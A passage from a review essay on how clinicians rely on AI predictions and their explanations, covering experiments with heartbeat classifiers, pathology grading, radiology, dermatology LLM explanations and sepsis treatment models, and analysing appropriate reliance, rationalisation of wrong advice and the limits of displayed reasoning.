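- **Functionality:** what information it uses, for example whether it has the patient's history.
- **Medical point of view:** who labelled the training data, and whether the model tends to grade cancers too severely or too leniently.
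- **Design objective:** what the developers optimised it for, such as missing few cancers or raising few false alarms.

This list covers the two limits of the heartbeat model that were hardest to discover from the screen. Doctors would have learned from a note on capabilities that the model was weak on supraventricular and fusion beats. They would have learned from notes on functionality and labelling that the cardiologists saw the surrounding beats, which the model was not given. Doctors would still need to examine individual cases, because such notes cannot settle a truly ambiguous beat or predict which small edit will flip a prediction.

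The 2021 study also shows why developers may not have the answers ready. Pathologists wanted to know how the model handled particular difficulties, such as crushed tissue, but the training images were labelled for cancer grade and not for these difficulties. The team could not calculate the model's performance on them until it had extended the labelling, which it did mainly to improve the model. Different engineers knew about different odd mistakes the model made, such as splitting a single gland in two and marking half of it as cancerous, which no pathologist would do.

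Performance figures alone did not help much, because the pathologists did not know how their own error rates compared with the model's. The team found that the model was better than general pathologists at telling grade group 1 cancers, the lowest grade, from group 2. It therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the model's suggestion carefully when it chose group 1, to avoid grading the cancer too severely.

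Twenty pathologists received these materials before an eight-week study in which they graded biopsies with and without the model. Seventeen completed a questionnaire afterwards, and nine of them mentioned the advice when asked what they remembered. Their average accuracy was compared with that of the eight who did not mention it:

| | With the model | Without the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
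| Recalled the advice | 78% | 71% | 7 points |
| Did not recall it | 72% | 69% | 3 points |

The pattern fits the idea that knowing where a model is strong helps people use it. The two groups did not differ significantly without the model, so general skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But Cai and colleagues made the comparison after seeing who remembered the advice, and they say that it cannot establish cause. Pathologists who paid more attention to the model might have both remembered the advice and gained more from the predictions. An experiment that gave the advice to a random half of the participants would show whether the advice itself helped.

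The advice also covered when to listen to the model. Nobody tested whether the materials helped pathologists catch its mistakes, although a few said they were less startled by known errors, such as false highlights on damaged tissue. Almost half of the respondents did not mention the main advice despite weekly reminders, and one found it hard to absorb the material before using the tool. A single briefing is therefore unlikely to be enough. In *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaborative Decision Making* (2024), Lee, Choo and Thilarajah said it was still poorly understood how to introduce such systems to people without a technical background. They interviewed 12 health professionals and four students on the subject.

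### Could doctors predict the next mistake?

Suresh and colleagues conclude that their tools helped doctors build intuition about the model's "capabilities and limitations". They do not report checking what participants said about the model's strengths and weaknesses against its performance, or testing whether participants could predict its errors on new beats.

Such a test would be simple to run. After using a tool, doctors would see new beats without the model's output and predict, for each one, which class the model would choose and whether that choice would be right. The two answers measure different abilities, because spotting an error also requires reading the beat correctly. P9 might predict the model's output well but its errors badly.

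Overall accuracy could mislead as a score. A participant who always answered "the model will be right" would score about 98% on ordinary beats, and 67% on the mix used in the sessions, where four predictions in every 12 were wrong. Researchers should therefore report separately how many errors the doctors foresaw and how many correct predictions they wrongly doubted.

Researchers should also compare the tools with a one-sentence warning that the model is unreliable on supraventricular and fusion beats. If doctors could recognise those two classes and doubted every prediction about them, they would foresee most of the model's mistakes without seeing any explanations. Recognising the classes from one isolated beat is difficult, though past examples or an editor might help. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much the tools add to what the developers could have told doctors at the start.

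## Accepting and rejecting wrong predictions

Suresh and colleagues recorded whether doctors agreed with each of the heartbeat model's predictions, including the wrong ones, but did not ask them to predict its mistakes. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one.

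This definition is easy to apply to a heartbeat, because the predicted class is either right or wrong. It is harder to apply to a number. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied estimates of a fetus's age, where any estimate is likely to be off by at least a few days. They therefore judged the model against the doctor. The doctor makes a first estimate d₁ alone, sees the model's estimate m, and makes a second estimate d₂. If y is the true age, then

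R = 1 if |d₂ − m| < |d₁ − m|, and 0 otherwise;

E = 1 if |m − y| < |d₁ − y|, and 0 otherwise.

Doctors rely on a model appropriately if they move towards its estimate when it is closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and don't move towards it otherwise. Suppose a fetus is 20 weeks old. A doctor who first says 24 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 21 and moves to 22 has relied on the model appropriately. A doctor who first says 20.5 weeks, sees an estimate of 23 and moves to 22 has over-relied on it, because the first estimate was closer to the truth than the model's.

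Both definitions depend on the correct answer, which the doctor doesn't have at the time. A doctor can have good reasons to follow a model that turns out to be wrong, so a single case is weak evidence about her judgement. The rates over many cases are better evidence.

### Agreement in the heartbeat study

Each of the 14 participants judged four wrong predictions and eight correct ones on each screen, making 56 judgements of wrong predictions and 112 of correct ones per screen. The counts below are approximate because they come from the average rates that Suresh and colleagues published.

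| Screen | Agreed with wrong predictions | Agreed with correct predictions | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights from LIME | 73% (41 of 56) | 64% (72 of 112) | −9 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 48% (27 of 56) | 70% (78 of 112) | +22 points |
| Neighbours and input editor | 50% (28 of 56) | 67% (75 of 112) | +17 points |

Participants who could tell good predictions from bad ones would agree with the model much more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With the highlights, participants agreed slightly more often when it was wrong. The highlights may not fully explain this. A network is likely to misclassify a beat that resembles another class, and the same resemblance could mislead a doctor.

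With the neighbours, participants accepted about 14 fewer wrong predictions without becoming more suspicious of correct ones. The editor made no visible difference to this result.

Suresh and colleagues did not report a significance test. The rates for wrong predictions varied between participants, with standard deviations of 23 points for the highlights and 27 for the neighbours. If participants' rates on the two screens were unrelated, the 25-point difference has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so differences between participants probably don't explain it. But each screen had only four wrong predictions, and a single misleading beat could account for 14 of its 56 judgements. The screens also used different prediction rules, and possibly different beats, so the form of the explanation may not be the only cause of the difference.

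"Not sure" counted as not agreeing. Suresh and colleagues say that participants often asked for more information about the signal or the patient instead of disagreeing with a wrong prediction. The 29 wrong predictions that participants did not accept when shown the neighbours therefore include both errors they spotted and errors that only made them hesitate. Hesitation is sensible when a doctor sees one beat in isolation, and it could prevent a mistake. But participants also failed to accept about a third of the correct predictions, which on a ward could mean unnecessary tests.

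Across correct and wrong predictions combined, participants responded appropriately to about 52% with the highlights, 64% with the neighbours and 61% with the editor. Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 67% of the time but would have missed every error.

### Giving up the right answer

The agreement rates don't show how participants came to accept a wrong prediction. Some may have misread the beat from the start. Others gave up the right answer and rationalised the model's wrong one, like the physician (P7) who ended up calling an abnormal beat normal.

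Seven participants did this while using the highlights, five of them physicians and two of them students. Suresh and colleagues link the behaviour to the probability score. Most participants felt reassured by the highlight screen only when the probability was very high and the predicted class matched their own. When the classes differed, participants could not tell from the score whose reading was better, and they often changed theirs to match the model's.

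P4, another of the seven, responded differently to the neighbours, refusing to "just listen to the machine" when a result gave too little information. The traces had given P4 something to object to. Better material did not always lead to better reasoning, though. P9, who had also rationalised a wrong prediction with the highlights, was later reassured by the editor because of a mistaken belief that ventricular beats are narrow.

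The count of seven people does not show how many of the 41 accepted errors involved rationalisation. To find out, Suresh and colleagues would have had to ask for a diagnosis before showing each prediction.

Having to give reasons aloud may have encouraged participants to rationalise. They were speaking to researchers who had told them that the model performed well, so agreeing with it required less justification than disagreeing. Giving reasons for an answer may also make people more convinced of it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1991 review by Koehler on how explaining and imagining can inflate confidence.

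Speech is unlikely to be the whole cause. Participants had the same instruction on every screen, yet they accepted far fewer wrong predictions with the neighbours. In later studies of language models, doctors also abandoned correct answers when they didn't have to talk. To measure the effect of speech, researchers could collect a first answer for every case, have a random half of the doctors work in silence, and compare how often each half changes a right answer to a wrong one.

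### Experiments that measured the effect of explanations

The fetal ultrasound study had fewer participants than the heartbeat study but many more judgements. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar all estimated the fetus's age from each of 65 head images. They did this three times, at least a day apart, first without the model, then with its estimate (usually a range of about two weeks), and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation resembled the neighbour display for heartbeats in that it matched parts of the image with similar parts of training images.

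| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Seeing the model's estimate significantly reduced participants' error, but adding the explanation had no further significant effect on error or on appropriate reliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. In the last stage, under-reliance on the model was about twice as common as over-reliance. The participants' reluctance to follow the model is surprising because they normally date a pregnancy by measuring the head and had no training in judging age by eye.

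The explanation's effect varied widely between participants, which the averages don't show. Six became more accurate with it and four became less accurate. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The second participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

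Nicolson and colleagues found that participants who called the explanations helpful tended to be those who improved. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, but with ten participants they could have detected only a strong pattern. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the small average gain.

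A simulated study of lung scans also found that explanations made little difference to decisions. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, recruited 20 participants, mostly radiologists, from seven Dutch hospitals. Each participant assessed seven CT scans for nodules, small spots that may be cancerous. They recorded an assessment of each scan and could revise it after seeing a neural network's output. Everyone saw which nodules the network had detected, whether it classed them as benign or malignant, and how confident it was. Half also saw each nodule's size, solidity, margin and location as an explanation.

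Across 140 assessments, the radiologists changed the nodules they reported 27 times and their follow-up advice 12 times. Of the 12 changes in advice, seven corrected an error, one introduced an error, and four replaced one wrong answer with another, which raised the number of assessments with correct advice from 94 to 100. The explanations lowered trust in the system but did not significantly affect how often radiologists changed their assessments.

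The follow-up advice changed only 12 times, so this study could not have detected a modest effect on it. Two expert radiologists wrote the nodule descriptions, but the participants believed that they came from the AI. The study can therefore show how radiologists respond to a list of relevant features, but the list contained no information about how the network had reached its classification. Some participants had reasonable doubts when they noticed that the system gave different risks to nodules with similar descriptions.

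Neither study used heartbeats. In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to the highlight screen. They tracked the eyes of 23 physicians at a German university hospital as each read nine ECGs: three without support, three with the relevant segments marked in colour, and three with a written diagnosis. Average accuracy was 56% without support, 66% with the markings and 80% with the diagnosis. Only the difference between no support and the written diagnosis was statistically significant.

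Physicians spent 50% of their viewing time on the relevant segments when these were marked and 31% when they were not, but time spent on those segments was unrelated to accuracy. Many physicians found the markings distracting and hard to ignore. These findings fit the complaint in the heartbeat study that a highlight shows where to look but not what to look for.

The markings and diagnoses were always correct, because the researchers had prepared them from a teaching website, although the physicians believed they came from a good but imperfect algorithm. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a marked segment makes a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. The physicians relied too little on the diagnoses, since their accuracy reached only 80% with the right answer printed beside the trace. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have rejected a diagnosis when they could not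 find the evidence for it.

### When the advice is wrong

Other experiments examined wrong advice more directly, with mostly discouraging results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) summarises a 2023 trial with 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help clinicians notice the bias. A 2024 radiography study by Prinster and colleagues was more favourable to explanations of single cases. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists who received explanations based on image features were more accurate and more receptive to the advice than those who received prototypes describing the model's general behaviour.

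*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions about referring patients for glaucoma, an eye disease. Explanations computed after the prediction made participants more likely to follow incorrect recommendations. People working with the AI also remained less accurate than the AI alone, which was right in 80% of cases. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians. Half trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested, and 88% thought it important for an AI to explain its diagnosis.

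*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), a study of genetic syndromes that are visible in the face, reports a small result in the other direction. Wrong predictions reduced participants' confidence by an average of 0.154 points with an explanation and 0.056 without one. Explanations may therefore have helped participants sense that something was wrong, but both figures were highly uncertain.

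A 2025 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, concluded that the correctness of the advice and the clinician's prior attitude to AI had more consistent effects than explanations did. This seems a fair reading of the experiments, and it makes the heartbeat study's result for neighbours, a large drop in accepted errors, unusual. That result needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

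### Written explanations from language models

When a tool highlights parts of the input or shows similar cases, the doctor has to work out the reasons for the prediction. A language model can write out reasons in the words a colleague would use, and can do this as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Each physician saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. A neural network that was right about 79% of the time also generated a diagnosis for each photograph. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to see the network's prediction and confidence score either alone or with one of three additions: a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from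 GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images.

Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. The gains were this large because the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases. After adjustment for the physicians' backgrounds, the gain was 8.1 points smaller with the explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268), with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The study therefore gives no sign that adding the explanation improved accuracy, but it can't establish that it did harm.

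Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. They contrast this with results from 623 members of the public, who had the easier task of deciding whether a mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Written explanations raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, a bigger swing than with any other display.

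The physicians' resilience to wrong predictions is less impressive than it sounds, because they had little accuracy to lose. They saw roughly 380 wrong predictions in all, about 2.5 each. If they would have got 11.5% of those cases right unaided, only about 44 correct answers were at risk, spread over four displays. Medical students relied on the AI more on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise offers some protection.

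The written explanations had one apparent benefit, a closer match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.494 with the explanations and 0.084 without AI. When the prediction was wrong, the explanations still improved the match, whereas the other displays made it worse. This could matter even if accuracy stays the same, because doctors who know when they are likely to be mistaken can ask for help.

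The correlation between confidence and accuracy (0.494, p = 0.010) corresponds to about 26 data points, far fewer than the hundreds of diagnoses that physicians made with the written explanations, so it seems to compare physicians with one another. If so, the more confident physicians were also more accurate, but an individual physician may still have been unable to tell which of her own answers to doubt.

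### Step-by-step reasons and cited sources

The format of a written explanation may matter more than whether there is one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. A control group worked without AI, while the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

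The step-by-step group did best, with an accuracy 12.2 points above the control group's and 7.2 points above that of the group with short answers. The radiologists' responses to wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations are more relevant here:

| Format of the advice | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Short answer | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

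Spitzer and colleagues argue that visible reasoning helped radiologists assess the advice. It may have helped compared with the list, but radiologists followed errors at the same rate as with the short answer. The advantage in accuracy over the short answer is also fragile. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate, so the visible-reasoning group received a correct diagnosis in 80% of cases and the short-answer group in 75%. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format. However, this restriction also removed cases in which the format could have made the most difference.

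Citations are another way to support an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether the cited sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

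Because the physicians had committed themselves first, Chanda and colleagues could measure what the heartbeat study could not. They calculated how often physicians who were wrong adopted a correct answer, and how often physicians who were right held out against a wrong one. Both rates were about 64%. They looked very different once the researchers took the physicians' ratings of the sources into account:

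| The physician's rating of the sources | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports the answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

In 15 of 23 cases, physicians gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the wrong one. This resembles rationalisation, and it happened without the physicians having to think aloud.

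The numbers are small, and the direction of cause is uncertain. A source that seemed to support the answer may have changed the physician's mind, or a physician who was already wavering may have read the source more generously. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations, so it can't show whether citations made physicians more likely to accept errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more general experiment on how people use AI advice, compared advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference well within chance. Average appropriate reliance can therefore improve even when people get no better at catching errors.

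### Does displayed reasoning invite deference?

In November 2026, Lack and colleagues argued that models should not routinely show users reasons for their outputs. Their argument concerns chain-of-thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer. Generating this text can make the answer more accurate, but the text may not faithfully describe how the model arrived at its answer, whether users see it in full or as a summary.

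The argument is that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation, so readers come to see the system as something that can reason. They defer to it only if they also believe that it knows more than they do, and decades of claims about machines outperforming doctors have encouraged that belief. The displayed reasons can then replace the doctor's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. In a 2025 study of paediatric care that Lack and colleagues cite, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts said that "the model must know something I don't".

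Lack and colleagues add that even a perfectly faithful explanation of how a model reached a wrong answer won't necessarily lead anyone to reject the answer. They would rather rely on clinical studies that show when a tool improves care and where it tends to fail, much as doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism they don't fully understand.

The paper presents no new data, and the available experiments support only part of its argument. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations did not follow more wrong diagnoses than those who saw short answers, which is evidence against the idea that displayed reasoning generally produces deference. Lack and colleagues themselves describe deference as conditional and cite the physicians in the dermatology experiment as an example of resistance.

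The better match between confidence and accuracy in that experiment is weaker counter-evidence because it concerns how sure physicians were, not whether they followed the AI. It may also reflect differences between physicians. The explanations were not chain-of-thought either, since GPT-4V wrote them for diagnoses that a separate network had already made, and so they could not record that network's reasoning. At most, the finding suggests that some physicians read fluent explanations critically.

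The case for showing reasons as a safeguard is also weak. Neither the radiology experiment nor *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people rejected more wrong answers when they saw written reasons than when they didn't. This evidence doesn't justify banning written reasons, but hospitals should not rely on them to catch a model's mistakes. The clinical experiments also used language models much less capable than current ones. Newer models should make fewer errors, but if their explanations are more convincing, doctors may find the remaining errors harder to spot.

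The timing of the advice may matter as well. Xu and colleagues had half their physicians make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output and showed the other half the output straight away. With written explanations, showing the AI first raised the proportion of physicians they classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. They classed physicians as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right, which would also describe many physicians who found the cases difficult. Xu and colleagues still recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests the opposite order, because suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. Early advice may do more good when it is right and more harm when it is wrong. If so, the best order depends on how often the model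 errs and how serious its errors are.

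## Treatment decisions with no known right answer

To count how many wrong predictions doctors accept, researchers need to know which predictions are wrong. Cardiologists had labelled every beat in the heartbeat study, but nobody can produce equivalent labels for sepsis treatments.

Sepsis often lowers blood pressure, so too little blood reaches the organs. Doctors can give intravenous fluid to fill the circulation, vasopressors to narrow the blood vessels, or both. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors choose which to give, how much and in what order, and they revise these choices as the patient responds. Guidelines suggest about 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, roughly two litres for a 70 kg adult, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low. They leave room for individual variation, and some experts now favour starting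 vasopressors sooner.

The patient's outcome does not show who was right. A patient can die after excellent treatment or survive poor treatment, and nobody sees what a different choice would have done. A death on the ninth day also follows dozens of separate decisions. Some treatments also serve as tests, as when a doctor gives a little fluid mainly to see whether the blood pressure rises.

### A model that learns from survival

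In 2023 Sivaraman and colleagues studied how clinicians use advice on these decisions. They retrained the AI Clinician, a well-known model that Komorowski and colleagues had published in 2018, on the records of 18,143 sepsis patients from one large hospital. The model uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding actions that lead to good results over a series of steps. It receives a reward when a patient survives and a penalty when a patient dies, and uses these to estimate which earlier treatments were better, without being told the correct one.

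The model divides each patient's stay into four-hour steps. A clustering program sorts the measurements at each step into 750 states, which are groups of patients with similar vital signs and laboratory results. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 possible actions. For each state s and action a, the model estimates a value Q. In the standard form of the method,

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)].

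Here P(s′ | s, a) is the share of past patients in state s who moved to state s′ after treatment a, r is the reward or penalty at that step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over the treatments available in the next state. A treatment can therefore have a high Q without an immediate benefit if it leaves patients in a state from which they tend to recover. The model recommends the treatment with the highest Q.

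Developers cannot mark these recommendations right or wrong, so they look at patients whose doctors happened to act as the model would have. One common method, weighted importance sampling, weights each patient's outcome by

ρ = [π₁(a₁) / π₀(a₁)] × [π₁(a₂) / π₀(a₂)] × …

At each step, π₁ is the probability that the model would choose the treatment the patient received, and π₀ is the probability that doctors would. The method becomes less reliable over a long stay. If the doctors and the model agreed on two-thirds of decisions, independently at each step, they would agree on all 30 steps of a five-day stay for only about one patient in 190,000. A few patients can therefore dominate the result. Sivaraman and colleagues obtained a value of 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, similar to the original model's, but they acknowledge criticism that this kind of evaluation can be biased.

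### Four patients and four screens

The 24 participants were 15 attending physicians (the most senior doctors), three fellows and six advanced practice providers, who are not physicians but also make treatment decisions. Each thought aloud about four real patients. For fluids and for vasopressors, they chose whether to start or increase the treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. The four screens always came in the same order:

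1. The patient's data, with no AI advice.
2. The AI's recommended doses, as text.
3. The same kind of text with a SHAP chart of the five measurements that did most to place the patient in a particular state.
4. The text with a chart of five treatments ranked by the model, coloured by how often past clinicians had used each one for similar patients.

Compared with text alone, the SHAP chart raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale and of its effect on their confidence by 1.08 points. Yet their decisions barely changed. They matched the AI on both fluids and vasopressors about 42% of the time whichever AI screen they saw, compared with 33% without any advice.

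With 24 decisions per screen, this is a difference of about ten matches versus eight, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of explanations on agreement. The SHAP chart always came after the clinicians' first encounter with the AI, so some of the gain in usefulness ratings may have come from familiarity. Clinicians also rated patients 1.08 points more challenging on the last screen than on the first. The SHAP chart may have contributed to this, since one attending reported spending more mental energy guessing where the advice came from when the chart included an unexpected measurement, but tiredness could also have raised the ratings.

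The AI may have shifted some decisions without making them match its own recommendation. Clinicians agreed fully with the treatment most unaided attendings chose 63% of the time without AI advice and 50% of the time with it, although this difference was not statistically significant. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the attendings' choice, only six matched the AI's. This low number is partly expected, because the AI and most attendings favoured the same treatment for two of the four patients, so any decision that differed from the attendings' choice for those patients also differed from the AI's.

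A larger experiment that recorded exact doses did find an effect of advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw the AI Clinician's doses, with or without a list of the features that mattered most. Advice alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour, and advice with an explanation shifted them by 85 mL an hour, so the explanation had no measurable additional effect. These averages count changes in either direction and do not show that the prescriptions improved.

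Nagendran and colleagues also found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the advice that came with them. The higher usefulness ratings in the think-aloud study are therefore poor evidence that SHAP helped anyone decide.

### Negotiating with a recommendation

The recordings suggest one reason why the agreement rate stayed flat. Many clinicians neither accepted nor rejected a recommendation as a whole. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups:

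| Pattern | Participants | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It had no visible effect on any decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected, changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed it completely when unsure and dismissed it otherwise |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

Each label describes a clinician's overall behaviour, which varied considerably between decisions. The 12 negotiators made 36 decisions with the AI, and the advice did not influence 18 of them. In 14 decisions, they agreed with the AI about either fluids or vasopressors but not both. The two clinicians who always relied on the AI were both attendings, so inexperience does not explain their behaviour, but the groups are too small to rule out a link with seniority.

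One decision by an attending physician, P7, shows how negotiation worked. The AI's advice included norepinephrine, a vasopressor. P7 treated the drug, the dose and the timing as separate questions:

| Part of the advice | P7's response |
|---|---|
| Use norepinephrine | "I don't necessarily disagree" |
| The recommended dose | Relatively small |
| Start it in this four-hour step | Give fluids first, and add the drug if there is no response within a couple of hours |

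The answer form had no option for a plan that depended on the patient's response. If P7 chose to leave vasopressors unchanged for now, the form would record a disagreement with the recommendation, even though P7 might give the drug two hours later.

The records also cannot show whether the delay was wise, because the patient's real doctors had already chosen a treatment. If the fluid restored the patient's blood pressure, P7 would have avoided an unnecessary drug. If it did not, the patient's organs would have gone short of blood for longer, and the extra fluid might have had to be removed.

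Another attending, P18, wanted to restart vasopressors. The chart of alternatives showed that very few clinicians had done so for similar patients, and P18 settled on fluids as a "reasonable choice". The decision has no known right answer, so it is unclear whether P18 was rationalising, like the heartbeat participants who talked themselves out of a correct answer, or had learned something useful from other doctors' experience.

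Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance. Negotiators kept several options in mind and could override part of the advice for a specific reason. This is a sensible way for experts to use an imperfect tool, provided they can tell which parts of the advice to keep. But the model rates combinations of treatments, so if it recommends fluid with a vasopressor, a doctor who gives only the fluid has chosen a different action, which may rank much lower. The text screen did not show that ranking, though the chart of alternatives could.

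### What clinicians objected to

Eleven participants said they would gather more information at the bedside. They could use ultrasound or raise the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart. This briefly imitates the effect of extra fluid and helps to show whether giving more would help. P21 would have used these tests to settle a disagreement with the AI over how much fluid to give. Others wanted to know how ill the patient looked. The study gave this information to neither the clinicians nor the model, so the AI may have influenced clinicians more than it would on a ward, where they could examine the patient.

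Clinicians also found some doses absurd. One of the model's fluid levels was 75 mL over four hours, which P18 compared to "sprinkling water on her". The guideline amount for a 70 kg adult is 28 times as much. The developers had set the levels so that each covered a similar number of past decisions. Patients receive little fluid in most four-hour periods, so the levels did not match the amounts that doctors order to raise a patient's blood pressure.

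The four-hour steps caused a similar problem. They seemed reasonable for stable patients, but several clinicians would not commit to a riskier treatment for that long. P14 would give fluid and check its effect within an hour or two.

Objections based on guidelines were the hardest to assess. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow guidelines, and P19 rejected one recommendation because "we never jump straight to vasopressors". Another participant began to lose faith in the AI when it advised a vasopressor for a patient who did not seem to have low blood pressure. A departure from normal practice might be an error or the kind of improvement that justifies building the model. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation study, calls this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The AI recommends actions that work better on average but may be wrong for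 a particular patient, and it gives doctors no context for judging whether a recommendation is right for the patient they are treating.

The SHAP chart could not resolve the dilemma because it showed only why the model had placed a patient in a certain state. P24 wanted to know why a low blood urea level should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors. The chart did not answer this question about treatment, so P24 went against the AI.

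Some clinicians wanted a randomised trial before they would trust such a tool. Sivaraman and colleagues see this as circular, because clinicians will not follow the advice without a successful trial, and a trial cannot succeed unless they follow it. Negotiation would complicate a trial further, because the investigators would have to decide how to count a doctor who followed half the advice two hours late. P17 proposed a simpler test, which was to trust the AI if it matched P17's own decisions 95% of the time. A model that passed this test might save P17 from being woken at night, but it would not improve on P17's judgement.

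### Eight kinds of information

Sivaraman and colleagues began their 2026 study by following six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. Clinicians saw little need for AI in the early, routine steps of sepsis care. They were more interested in help with patients who had several conditions at once and with decisions that varied from doctor to doctor. One called a specialised unit "an evidence-free zone". The five clinicians who discussed a sepsis case for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) were similarly sceptical of AI for initial fluids but more open to it for later fluid decisions and the choice of vasopressor.

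The team built a new model around similar patients. A neural network received damaged versions of patient records and learned to restore the originals. For a new patient, the program retrieved the 100 nearest neighbours, much as in the heartbeat study, and used them to produce eight kinds of information:

- the features that the patient shared with the neighbours, and the features that were unusual among them;
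- a risk score, and whether the risk differed for neighbours who had received a particular treatment plan;
- how often clinicians had chosen a plan for the neighbours, and whether most of them had chosen the same one;
- a mention of a possible plan, and a recommendation of one as the best.

The researchers combined these into seven interfaces. They could not test every piece separately, because a screen cannot show the risk under a plan without mentioning the plan. Each of the 25 physicians, all clinical fellows, considered four complicated patients, three with AI, using a different interface each time, and one without AI.

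From the recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified eleven ways in which the information influenced reasoning:

| Pattern of influence | What the physician did |
|---|---|
| Considering alternatives | Thought about a plan because the screen mentioned it |
| Inspiration | Began a new line of reasoning after a surprising output |
| Second-guessing | Came to doubt a plan already in mind |
| Resolving contradictions | Looked for evidence to reconcile conflicting signs |
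| Uncertainty calibration | Decided how much priority to give to gathering information |
| Confirmation | Became more confident in an existing view |
| Acceptance | Adopted the AI's plan before forming one |
| Justified rejection | Disagreed, and developed reasons for another plan |
| Adaptation | Changed the timing or conditions of the AI's plan |
| Plan preference | Used the information to choose between plausible plans |
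| Acknowledging equipoise | Recognised that no option was clearly better |

This list is more precise than the four groups from 2023 because the researchers could record a physician adapting one recommendation and rejecting the next.

### Diuretics and a heart valve

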